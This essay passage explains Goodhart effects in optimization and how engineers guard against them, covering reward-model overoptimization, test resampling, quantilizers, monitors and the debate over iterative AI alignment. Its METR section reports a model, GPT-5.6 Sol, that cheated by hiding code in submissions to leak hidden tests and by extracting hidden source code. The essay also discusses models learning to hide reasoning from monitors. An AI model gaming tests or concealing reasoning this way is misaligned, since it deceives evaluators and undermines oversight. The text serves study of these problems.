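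In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens to real quality under this pressure, using models from the GPT-3 series. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, to define quality. The gold model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those choices. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model wrote n answers to a prompt, the proxy chose the one it scored highest, and the gold model scored that answer.

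To measure the strength of the search, Gao and colleagues used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. It compares how likely each answer is after optimization with how likely it was before, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the optimized model's answers. For best-of-n,

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

They define d as the square root of KL. With n = 1 there is no selection, and d is zero. The gold score R, counted from the starting model's average, followed

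R = d(a − bd)

Here a is the gain in real quality per unit of d at the start, and b is how fast that gain shrinks as the search gets stronger. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so R peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). At twice that distance, the selected answers are no better than unselected ones. The table uses invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Real quality (R) |
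|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, drawing about 150 answers gives the largest gain. Stopping at ten loses a sixth of that gain, and drawing 60,000 loses a third.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it with searches up to 60,000. It held, which is stronger evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the results afterwards. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so they tolerated more search. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 was barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues think b mostly reflects the extremal mechanism, because selection favours answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

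The numbers do not carry over between search methods. With reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself in many small steps, the curve was

R = d(a − b ln d)

with different values of a and b, and both the rise and the fall needed a much larger divergence. A developer who found a safe stopping distance for one method could not use it for the other.

The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judgment. It was the same kind of model as the proxies and may have shared some of their errors in predicting what people want. Quality as people would judge it could therefore have peaked earlier than the gold score did. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

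### Why the largest errors decide the outcome

Whether further search is useless or harmful depends largely on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger, which is a property of the *tail* of the error distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* for a score that equals the real value plus an independent error.

An invented example shows why. Half of all designs have a real value of 1 and half have a real value of 0. A design that scores 5 is either good with an error of 4 or worthless with an error of 5. The odds that it is good depend on how much more common an error of 4 is than an error of 5. The table gives these odds for three kinds of error, all with a standard deviation of 0.5. For the power law, the probability density falls with the fourth power of the error.

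| Score | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 403 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 3 | 22,000 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 5.1 to 1 |
| 5 | 66 million to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 10 | over 10^16 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

With normal errors, a higher score is always better evidence that the design is good. With exponential errors, a score of 10 is no better evidence than a score of 2, so the extra search is wasted but does no harm. With power-law errors, the chance that the design is good falls from 94% at a score of 2 to 60% at a score of 10, because an error of 10 is nearly as common as one of 9, so more search gives a worse design with a higher score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same three patterns when real values are normally distributed in the case of normal errors and spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the other two cases.

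They also offer a rough guide to how selective a search may be when the tails are heavy. If the score has a correlation of ρ with real value, harm can begin once the search keeps less than about √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates. By this guide, a correlation of 0.9 allows a search to keep as few as about half of the candidates, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. The guide is often too cautious. In one of their examples, where real values also had a heavy tail, the formula gave a limit of 1 candidate in 256, but harm began only at about 1 in 4 million.

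If the errors depend on the real value, the harm can be unlimited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the worst designs have the heaviest tails, so a hard enough search selects designs that are as bad as anyone cares to name. But dependence isn't always dangerous. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* considers normal real values with variance v and normal errors with variance w, where c is the covariance between them. For a very high score, the expected real value is the score multiplied by

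(v + c) / (v + w + 2c)

This is positive whenever v is larger than w, so more search keeps helping if real differences between designs are larger than the errors.

Developers of language models often try to limit the damage with a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the starting model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this works when errors have light tails but can fail completely when the tails are heavy. Suppose an error larger than t has a probability of 1/t³. An optimized model could give the starting model's usual answers 99.9% of the time and, in the other 0.1%, choose answers that the reward model overrates by more than a million. Its average reward would rise by at least 1,000, while its real quality would hardly change. Its divergence would be only about 0.03, compared with 1.4 for choosing the best of ten answers. If errors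 were exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, the same strategy would require a divergence of about 1,000.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined were consistent with light tails, but this is only partly reassuring, because the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiment fell anyway. The favourable theorems also assume that errors are independent of real value, which may not hold for answers unlike those in the training data. Engineers who have a second measure can check both the tails and the independence assumption on their own candidates, by looking at how large the biggest disagreements between the two measures are and which designs have them.

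### Drawing programs until one passes

A language model can write program after program until one passes a set of tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, examined how many of the programs found this way are correct. They had each model write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks with a few tests each. They then ran the programs that passed on an extended version of HumanEval with many more tests. They did the same with 50 programs per task on a second collection, MBPP.

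Let c be the share of a model's programs that are correct, and f the share that are wrong but pass the original tests. Of the programs that pass, a fraction

c / (c + f)

is correct, however many the model writes. More attempts raise the chance of finding a program that passes, but they cannot raise this fraction. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had a lower fraction. Several of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, even with unlimited attempts.

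More attempts can even reduce the value of the result, because tasks differ in difficulty. In an invented example, half the tasks are easy, with c = 0.5 and f = 0.02, and half are hard, with c = 0.01 and f = 0.05. A correct program scores 1 point, a wrong one that passes loses 1 point, and finding no program that passes scores 0.

| Attempts allowed | Average points per task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
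| 4 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.13 |

The first few attempts solve most of the easy tasks. After that, almost every new pass comes from a hard task, where five out of six passing programs are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. Once wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computing. When the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the benefit of a correct one, the best number for some weak models was zero.

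The effect came largely from the tasks with the poorest tests, so better tests would reduce it. People wrote the original tests, and results could differ with tests written by a language model. But the gap was visible only because the researchers did not use the extended tests to select programs. If they had also judged the programs with the original tests, every selected program would have looked correct.

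### A model that looks for the tests

Stroebl and colleagues' models passed weak tests by chance, but newer models sometimes cheat. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

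| How METR scores attempts to cheat | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. Counting an attempt that used a shortcut as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might otherwise have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving it out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, and only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

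One way the model cheated was to hide code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The tests were secret, but the model could interact with the system that held them and could learn something from each submission. Keeping a test secret therefore also requires controlling everything the test system sends back.

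METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the general trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The same problem affects the detection of cheating. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported bad behaviour, partly because OpenAI does not train its models against their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write before answering. If developers penalized suspicious reasoning during training, the model might learn to hide it, and the developers would lose an independent measurement. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

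### Choosing a remedy and paying for it

Hidden tests are the protection that takes the least effort, but they protect less each time developers learn a result. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, each pass-or-fail answer can add 693 to the number of failure-free tests needed, and each score rounded to a whole percentage can add 4,615. A set of 10,000 hidden tests can therefore support ten pass-or-fail answers, but only one rounded score.

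The same 10,000 tests can be reused for about 1,100 versions if developers stop at the first version that passes and learn only that the earlier ones failed, not even how long each ran before failing. Publishing detailed results removes almost all the protection this secrecy provides. For example, the passenger's side of the small-overlap crash test was effectively hidden until IIHS reported on it in 2016, and by 2017 some manufacturers had clearly responded.

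Fresh tests avoid this problem but cost more, since someone has to produce and run them each time. For language models, Gao and colleagues calculate how much developers gain by collecting new human judgements and training a new reward model in each of k rounds. If each round covers a distance of d/k, the reinforcement-learning formula gives

k × (d/k) × (a − b ln(d/k)) = d(a − b ln d) + bd ln k

The gain is bd ln k, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from ten to twenty. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add together, which Gao and colleagues did not test. New tests of the same kind also have the same blind spots. IIHS would have learned nothing about the passenger's side from a new set of crashes on the driver's side.

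Randomizing the conditions can cover such a blind spot without adding tests. If IIHS had announced in 2012 that it would toss a coin after receiving each car to choose which side to test, a manufacturer that strengthened only one side would have had an even chance of a bad result on each model, and a 97% chance of at least one bad result over five models. The drawback is some unfairness, because two models with the same weakness could be tested on different sides and get different results.

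Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* points out that laboratory conditions for emissions tests can be easy to predict and beat. A random schedule of speeds would make the test harder to recognise. But software could still recognise the laboratory, for example by a steering wheel that never turns, so the test would also have to randomise anything else the product could use to tell a test from real use. The same article reports that seven makers of truck engines paid more than a billion dollars in 1998 to settle charges very similar to those against Volkswagen. A week after it accused Volkswagen in September 2015, EPA announced that it would start screening cars for software that recognises tests.

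Testing a product in the field gives it the least opportunity to behave differently during the test. Field testing can be affordable. The award for the road tests that exposed the Volkswagens was about $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). A broader study, ICCT (2014), covered 15 cars, 97 trips and 6,400 km. For crash tests, IIHS lets manufacturers submit their own passenger-side results if the car already has a good driver-side rating, and it occasionally runs an audit test. This is cheaper than testing every model, but it relies on manufacturers being honest between audits.

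Only field measurement can reveal how a product changes its surroundings. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the program has shown. The test used to choose the program's settings underestimated this shift. Across 100,000 random settings, the test score and the real value had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting had a real value of 56,539, but the one with the highest test score had a real value of only 986. Adding more hidden users to the test would not have helped if the test underestimated the shift for them too.

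The main drawback of field measurement is delay. The first Volkswagens with the software were from model year 2009, so they had been polluting for five years before the road tests. Field measurement also stops being independent once it becomes the official test. By 2014 a European working group was preparing to include road driving in the approval of new cars, which gives manufacturers a reason to tune cars to the routes, speeds and temperatures the rules allow. Regulators who adopt such a test need to keep some other measurements out of the rules, such as unannounced checks on customers' cars.

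## What to do where testing cannot reach

Hidden tests and field measurements reveal only the failures that happen while they are running. Some failures are too rare to show up in that time, some take decades to appear, and some would destroy the product or its surroundings the first time they happened. Engineers can guard against these failures in other ways, such as leaving spare strength or releasing the product gradually, and each protects against some kinds of failure better than others.

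### Safety factors

A *safety factor* is the ratio between the load at which a design should fail and the load engineers expect. Modern building codes split it into *partial factors*. The designer multiplies the expected load by one factor, divides the material's strength by another, and checks that the reduced strength exceeds the increased load. With factors of 1.5 and 1.1, a bracket that is expected to carry 10 kN needs a strength of 16.5 kN. Code committees choose the factors so that typical structures reach a target reliability.

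Suppose the largest load on a bracket in its lifetime is normally distributed, with an average of 10 kN and a standard deviation of 1.5 kN, and bracket strength is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 kN. The factor in the table is the average strength divided by the 10 kN average load. The last column applies if 1 design in 1,000 contains a gross error that leaves it with a third of its intended strength.

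| Safety factor | Extra mass | Calculated chance of breaking | Chance of breaking, with gross errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 560 |
| 2 | 100% | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

Raising the safety factor from 1.5 to 2 cuts the calculated risk about six-million-fold but the real risk by less than half. Thorburn and MacArthur, writing as European structural codes were being introduced, warned that too much emphasis on partial factors disguises the real risk of failure. They considered gross error in design or construction the greatest danger to the public.

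A safety factor protects well against a larger load of a known kind, because the structure fails in the way the engineers calculated, only at a higher load. It may do little against a mechanism they left out. The wind that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge exerted less than a fifth of the steady pressure the bridge was designed to withstand. If the twisting doubled in size every three minutes, as in the earlier illustration, a deck able to survive twice as much twisting would have lasted about three minutes longer. Resonance can also exceed what a safety factor allows for, since a structure with a damping ratio of 1% moves 50 times as far under a force at its natural frequency as under a steady force of the same size.

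*Probabilistic risk assessment*, which estimates the chance of each failure, is increasingly replacing safety factors. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that both are needed, because uncertainty usually prevents engineers from calculating an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that have no meaningful probability. Their argument is most convincing for dangers that extra material happens to resist, such as unexpected corrosion.

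Structural engineers also use what *Reliability based structural design* calls robustness design, which aims to limit the damage when something fails, whatever the cause. For example, they can remove one column at a time from the calculation and check that the rest of the building stands. A building that passes can survive failures nobody anticipated, as long as they destroy only one column. Passing the check takes extra material that carries little load in normal use, and an optimizer will remove that material unless the engineers make the check a requirement.

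The same safety factor can protect an optimized design less than it protected older ones. *Structural design code of the 21th century* describes a Technical University of Munich project on the "hidden safety" in building codes, whose simple formulas often err on the safe side. If a formula understates strength by 20%, a structure designed to a nominal factor of 1.5 has an actual factor of about 1.9, while an optimizer that uses an accurate model will produce a structure with an actual factor of 1.5.

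A record without collapses is weak evidence that a safety factor is right. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that engineers generally don't know how much strength structures have in reserve, because most never collapse. Loading a few samples until they break is more informative, especially if engineers record how each one breaks. A sample that fails at the expected load but in an unexpected place shows that the calculation missed something.

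### Robust optimization

Robust optimization, introduced earlier with the truss and the antenna, builds the margin into the search. Let x be the design, u a condition or an error in the data, and U the set of all the u that the engineers want to protect against. The optimizer solves

minimize over x: the largest f(x, u) for any u in U
subject to: g(x, u) ≤ 0 for every u in U

where f is the quantity to minimize, such as mass or drag, and g ≤ 0 expresses a requirement. For a linear requirement a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b, in which each aᵢ may be wrong by up to dᵢ, the worst case has a simple form:

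a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + d₁|x₁| + … + dₙ|xₙ| ≤ b

One inequality therefore covers infinitely many combinations of errors.

The size of U, the set of errors the design must withstand, largely determines how much reserve it needs. Suppose 100 separate errors can each add or remove up to 1 kilogram of load. Protecting against every combination requires a reserve of 100 kilograms. If the errors are independent and average zero, a standard inequality shows that 30 kilograms is enough at least 98.9% of the time. But if one badly calibrated scale caused all the errors, they would move together, and an extra 0.3 kilograms from each would use up the 30-kilogram reserve.

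The optimizer also tends to leave no margin beyond the edge of U. In an earlier example, a search for the lightest design removed the cooling fins because no test was hotter than 40 °C. If engineers extend U to 45 °C, the search restores the fins, but makes them just large enough for 45 °C. No choice of U protects against an effect that f and g leave out, so a truss protected against stray loads can still buckle if the calculation does not include buckling.

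When f is complicated, the program has to search for the worst condition and may not find it, so engineers can check the finished design with a different search method. They can also record conditions in service and count how many fall outside U. If many do, U was too small, even if nothing has failed yet.

### Weaker optimization

Engineers can also search less by giving the optimizer fewer variables. This made the wing sections in Drela's experiments smoother, but it can exclude the best designs. Using fewer variables also reduces the testing required. If each variable has ten settings, showing that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 95,000 failure-free tests with 40 variables and about 14,500 with 5.

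Stopping optimization early works best when a second measure shows that real performance has peaked. No measure can show this for failures that tests don't reveal, so engineers have to set a limit beforehand, such as a maximum number of candidates. They can judge that limit only indirectly, by comparing the observable faults that weak and strong searches produce. If the stronger search produces more of these, it probably produces more hidden faults too.

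Engineers can also keep the search close to proven designs. Restricting each variable to the range found in earlier products is simple, but the optimizer may then push 20 variables to the ends of their ranges at once, a combination that no earlier product had. Engineers can instead subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each design's score. *When to use quantilization* points out that maximizing this penalized score still tends to settle on one design. If that design has a hidden flaw, the search will select it every time.

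### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method called a *quantilizer* that avoids this by ranking options by score and picking at random from the top few percent. The method, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), needs a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each option under ordinary practice, such as how often human engineers would produce each design.

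Let D(a) be the base probability of design a, and let q be the share of the distribution that the quantilizer keeps. The kept designs have a total probability of q, so picking among them in proportion to D gives each one a probability of D(a)/q. Designs outside the top group have a probability of zero. (If several designs tie at the cutoff, the quantilizer picks them less often than D(a)/q.) Every design therefore satisfies

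Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Adding this up over all the designs with a hidden flaw gives

chance of picking a flawed design ≤ (share of ordinary designs with the flaw)/q

If one in a million ordinary designs has a fatal flaw, a design picked at random from the top-scoring 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of having it (0.000001/0.01), even if the flaw raises the score.

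For the best of a million random designs, the corresponding bound is 1, which offers no protection. If the flaw produces the highest scores, the winner has it whenever any of the million does, which happens 63% of the time. If the million are instead a fixed pool with exactly one flawed design, that design is certain to win.

The table shows the performance given up when scores are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The last column is the average score minus the largest expected loss, assuming the flaw lowers the score by 1,000 points.

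| Choice | Average score | Highest chance of the flaw | Average score minus largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ordinary design | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0 |
| Random pick from top 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.7 |
| Random pick from top 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.6 |
| Random pick from top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 |
| Best of a million | 4.86 | 1 | −995 |

Choosing from the top 1% instead of taking the best of a million gives up about 45% of the gain in score. In the earlier example, where the average true score is 50, the chosen design would have a true score of about 54.8 instead of 58.8.

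Drawing 100 ordinary designs and keeping the best has the same bound of 1 in 10,000, because each draw adds at most one chance in a million. The average score is slightly lower, at 2.51. The quantilizer also reduces the amount of ordinary testing needed. If at least 1% of designs pass every test and the ranking puts those first, a pick from the top 1% needs as many tests as a choice among 100 candidates. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it needs 7,598 tests, compared with 16,803 for a choice among a million candidates.

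The bound depends on how rare the flaw is among ordinary designs, which engineers seldom know. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that the rate is at most 1 in a million takes about 3 million ordinary designs without the flaw. If an industry has only 3,000 such designs, they support a limit of only 1 in 1,000, and the bound for the top 1% is then 1 in 10. The bound is useless once the flaw is as common as the share kept. For example, if 5% of ordinary designs lack cooling fins and those are the lightest, every design in the lightest 1% lacks them.

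Repeated choices weaken the protection. Suppose engineers choose ten parts separately, each from its own top 1%. If the flaw can occur in any single part, the risks add up to at most 1 in 1,000. But a flaw that requires a particular combination of all ten parts can become up to 100^10, or 10^20, times as likely as in ordinary practice. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes a form of independence between the harms.

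Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats the quantilizer as the solution to a worst-case problem. Let U now be the measured score, and I the hidden part of a design's value, which is negative for a hidden flaw. Ordinary designs lose at most k on average through I. The aim is to find the selection rule S that maximizes

the smallest possible average of U + I under S, over every I whose average under D is at least −k

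If hidden value can only be negative, a quantilizer has the best guarantee, which is its average score minus k/q. The last column of the table shows this guarantee for k = 0.001.

Which method has the best guarantee depends on which hidden values are possible. If hidden losses have a known limit but hidden benefits don't, either full optimization or copying ordinary practice has the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only copying has any guarantee. In that case, ordinary designs may do well on average because a few have large hidden benefits, and the quantilizer may discard those few.

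Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which a program could score well without doing what the designer wanted. In one, the score rewarded a walking robot for leaning forward, and full optimization taught it to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the full optimizer on all three tasks. A quantilizer that used the top 1% did substantially better than copying human demonstrations on the walking task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to a pinball game, where copying did better. Carey's programs had to learn the base distribution from samples, which introduces errors that the bound does not cover.

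### Proof

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a design meets a stated requirement for every input in a given set. One simple method combines tests with a known limit on how quickly the error can change. Suppose the input ranges from −1 to 1, and the error changes by at most 10 per unit of input. If engineers test 1,000 inputs spaced 0.002 apart, no input is more than 0.001 from a tested one, so the error anywhere is at most 0.01 larger than at the nearest test.

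Testing every combination of 1,000 values for each of ten inputs takes 1,000^10, or 10^30, tests. Verification programs avoid much of this work by checking whole regions of inputs at once, but the computation they need can still grow very quickly with the size of the design. Engineers may have to simplify the design or verify only a small part of it, such as a backup system.

A large advantage of proof for designs found by search is that it doesn't need to be stricter when the search considers more candidates. A sound proof method never accepts a design that violates the requirement, so a proof about the best of a million candidates is as strong as a proof about a single design. But if the verification program has an error, a large search may find a design that passes only because of that error.

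A proof covers only what is in the requirement. If a device is required to respond correctly to every signal, but the requirement doesn't cover heat, the optimizer can still remove the cooling fins. The requirement is then another proxy for what the designer wants, even if the device meets it perfectly.

The model of the environment also has to be right. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 56 metres to stop if it can brake at 8 metres per second squared. A proof that it always stops within 60 metres may be correct under that assumption, but on a slippery road where it can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 150 metres. Similarly, a proof based on the wiring diagram of Thompson's circuit would have missed the effect of cells that had no connected path to the output.

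Engineers can check the verification program by planting errors in the design to see whether the proof fails. They should also keep testing the real product inside the range the proof covers. Any violation of the proved property in that range means that the proof, the model or the construction is wrong, so even a few tests under varied conditions are useful.

### Operating limits and monitors

Engineers can restrict a design to the conditions in which they tested it, rather than make it work everywhere. A wind turbine, for example, may shut down when the wind exceeds 25 metres per second. A *monitor* measures the conditions and, when they leave the permitted range, triggers a *fallback*, such as shutting down or handing control to a simpler system.

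Let e be the failure rate in permitted conditions, s the share of use that falls outside them, and m the share of those departures that the monitor misses. If the design always fails outside the limits and the fallback always works, the overall failure rate is at most

e + s × m

With e = 0.001, s = 0.01 and m = 0.05, this is 0.0015, compared with about 0.011 without a monitor. Testing the monitor is also much easier than testing for a rare failure. If it detects all 59 departures in a test set chosen to represent those in real use, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of departures.

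Limiting a design to tested conditions reduces how much it can be used. Ten independent limits that each exclude 2% of use together exclude 18%, and false alarms add to this. Limits on single conditions can also allow untested combinations, such as the highest load at the lowest temperature. Ruling out these combinations is safer but excludes more use.

A monitor fails if it doesn't measure the condition that matters. Someone with a thermometer could have kept Thompson's circuit between 26 and 36 °C, but a thermometer wouldn't have detected someone unplugging the soldering iron that kept some of Layzell's oscillators running. A fallback also has to exist and work quickly enough. Closing a bridge in a high wind protects the traffic, but the wind can still damage the bridge.

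Engineers can check that the limits work by deliberately crossing them on a test rig and measuring how long the fallback takes. Once the design is in service, they should look for failures that occurred while the monitor reported normal conditions, because each one suggests that the limits are missing something. The monitor's readings shouldn't be part of the optimizer's score, or the optimizer may find designs that fail without triggering the alarm.

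### Staged release

*Staged release* extends the tested range gradually, as in the earlier example of self-driving vehicles. A company first supplies a few units or permits use only in mild conditions, then expands if nothing goes wrong. This delays full release and exposes early users to risk.

Small steps are safer than large ones. Under the earlier assumption that all failure rates were equally likely at the start, a product that has run without a failure has a 91% chance of getting through a stage that adds a tenth as many hours as it has already run, and a 9% chance if the stage adds ten times as many. But a company that increases total hours by a tenth at each stage needs about 24 stages to increase them tenfold.

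Experience with smaller steps doesn't reveal a mechanism that appears only at larger ones. The bridges in Sibly's study followed many successful shorter or stiffer spans. Engineers learn more at each stage if they count failures and also measure warning signs, such as how far a deck moves. If a warning sign grows faster than the model predicts, they can stop before anything breaks.

Releasing a design in stages limits the damage only if a failure in a small release does limited harm. The failure of one large dam can be a disaster, and a self-spreading computer program can spread far beyond its first users. If the first failure is catastrophic, there may be no later stage in which to apply what was learned.

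Staging also fails when harm is slow or invisible. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) gives the example of leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly but released lead that harmed people's health and behaviour. A test would have had to run for decades at large scale to reveal the problem. Suppose sales of a product double every year and its harm takes ten years to appear. By the time the first year's buyers become ill, the company will have sold about 2,000 times as many units in total as it sold in that first year. To catch such harm earlier, someone has to know what to measure, such as lead in people's blood.

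### The dispute over iterative design

John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, cites leaded gasoline in a broader argument about *iterative design*, the process of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He accepts that this works in most technical fields. He argues that if it also works for advanced AI, people will probably survive anyway, so those who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the cases where it fails.

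His most general reason for expecting failure is that selecting against visible problems favours hidden ones. In his example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, and they respond by making the software fail silently. He thinks that training AI models on human feedback also favours hidden problems, even when the models are weak, because people judge what they can see. He also argues that engineers can't learn from testing which questions to ask. Someone who asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator and finds that the generator works may never ask whether it is easy to turn into a bomb.

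Suppose developers find 100 faults, and training against them fixes 80 and hides the other 20. The system is much better than before and has no visible faults. But the developers have lost the evidence that would lead them to the remaining 20. Whether the system is safe depends on what those faults can do, so iteration can help considerably without being sufficient.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, had answered a similar argument two months earlier in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He agrees that developers must succeed on the first "critical" try, when failure would be irreversible, but argues that they can still learn beforehand. They can study small models of the expected failures, including deception, and try to meet standards for understanding a model's internal workings. He concedes that companies will probably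 be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures may not force them to solve it in time. He considers this a much greater obstacle for institutions than for the science.

Max Harms's reply to Wentworth, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), makes a more limited claim. Harms agrees that iterating towards a safe superintelligence would probably fail, but denies that anyone can know it would. He imagines starting with a roughly human-level system that mostly accepts correction, under close watch by cautious researchers. He gives a 25% chance that a sudden jump in ability would bring disaster, 50% for deception, and 70% for confusion about what to aim for. Treating these as independent gives a chance of success of

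0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

Harms presents this as thinking aloud. Without the independence assumption, the same three estimates are compatible with any chance of success from zero to 30%. If careful teams tend to avoid all three dangers together, the chance is above 11%.

In the discussion of that reply, Wentworth objects that training on behaviour selects for outputs that look right and does not directly shape the reasoning behind them. Harms compares this to testing whether a student understands algebra, where each harder test adds some evidence. Wentworth answers that when people understand a system poorly, they usually aren't measuring what they think they are, and may not even know which way a result should change their minds. This is a serious objection to any single test, but it is less convincing against a set of different tests with known answers, which can show whether a measurement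 works.

In a passage quoted in *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the pessimistic case that developers must make a superintelligence safe without ever thoroughly testing their methods in the conditions that matter, because in those conditions the system could already kill them. They compare this to designing space probes, which engineers can't retrieve for repairs after launch.

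The case for iteration draws on recent experience. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, progress has been more incremental than some people feared, and Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards along with their models. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that the problem increasingly looks solvable, though he acknowledges that earlier models cheated on software tests or deceived evaluators. Developers could work on those problems because they could see them. But at least one of them persisted. In June 2026, METR detected record cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol.

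The main disagreement is about how well behaviour in safe conditions predicts behaviour in dangerous ones. If the relationship changes gradually, each new model gives developers a chance to notice and adjust. If it changes abruptly once a system can escape control, tests below that point can't measure the change, just as tests below a regime boundary can't measure the gap above it. Developers would then have to predict the change by understanding how the system works.

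Experiments can settle part of the dispute. One team could train a model to have a specific fault, then train it further until the fault no longer shows in ordinary tests. A second team that hasn't been told what the fault is could then try to find it. If such teams usually succeed, problem-hiding is less of a threat to iteration than Wentworth believes, at least for models like those in the experiment.
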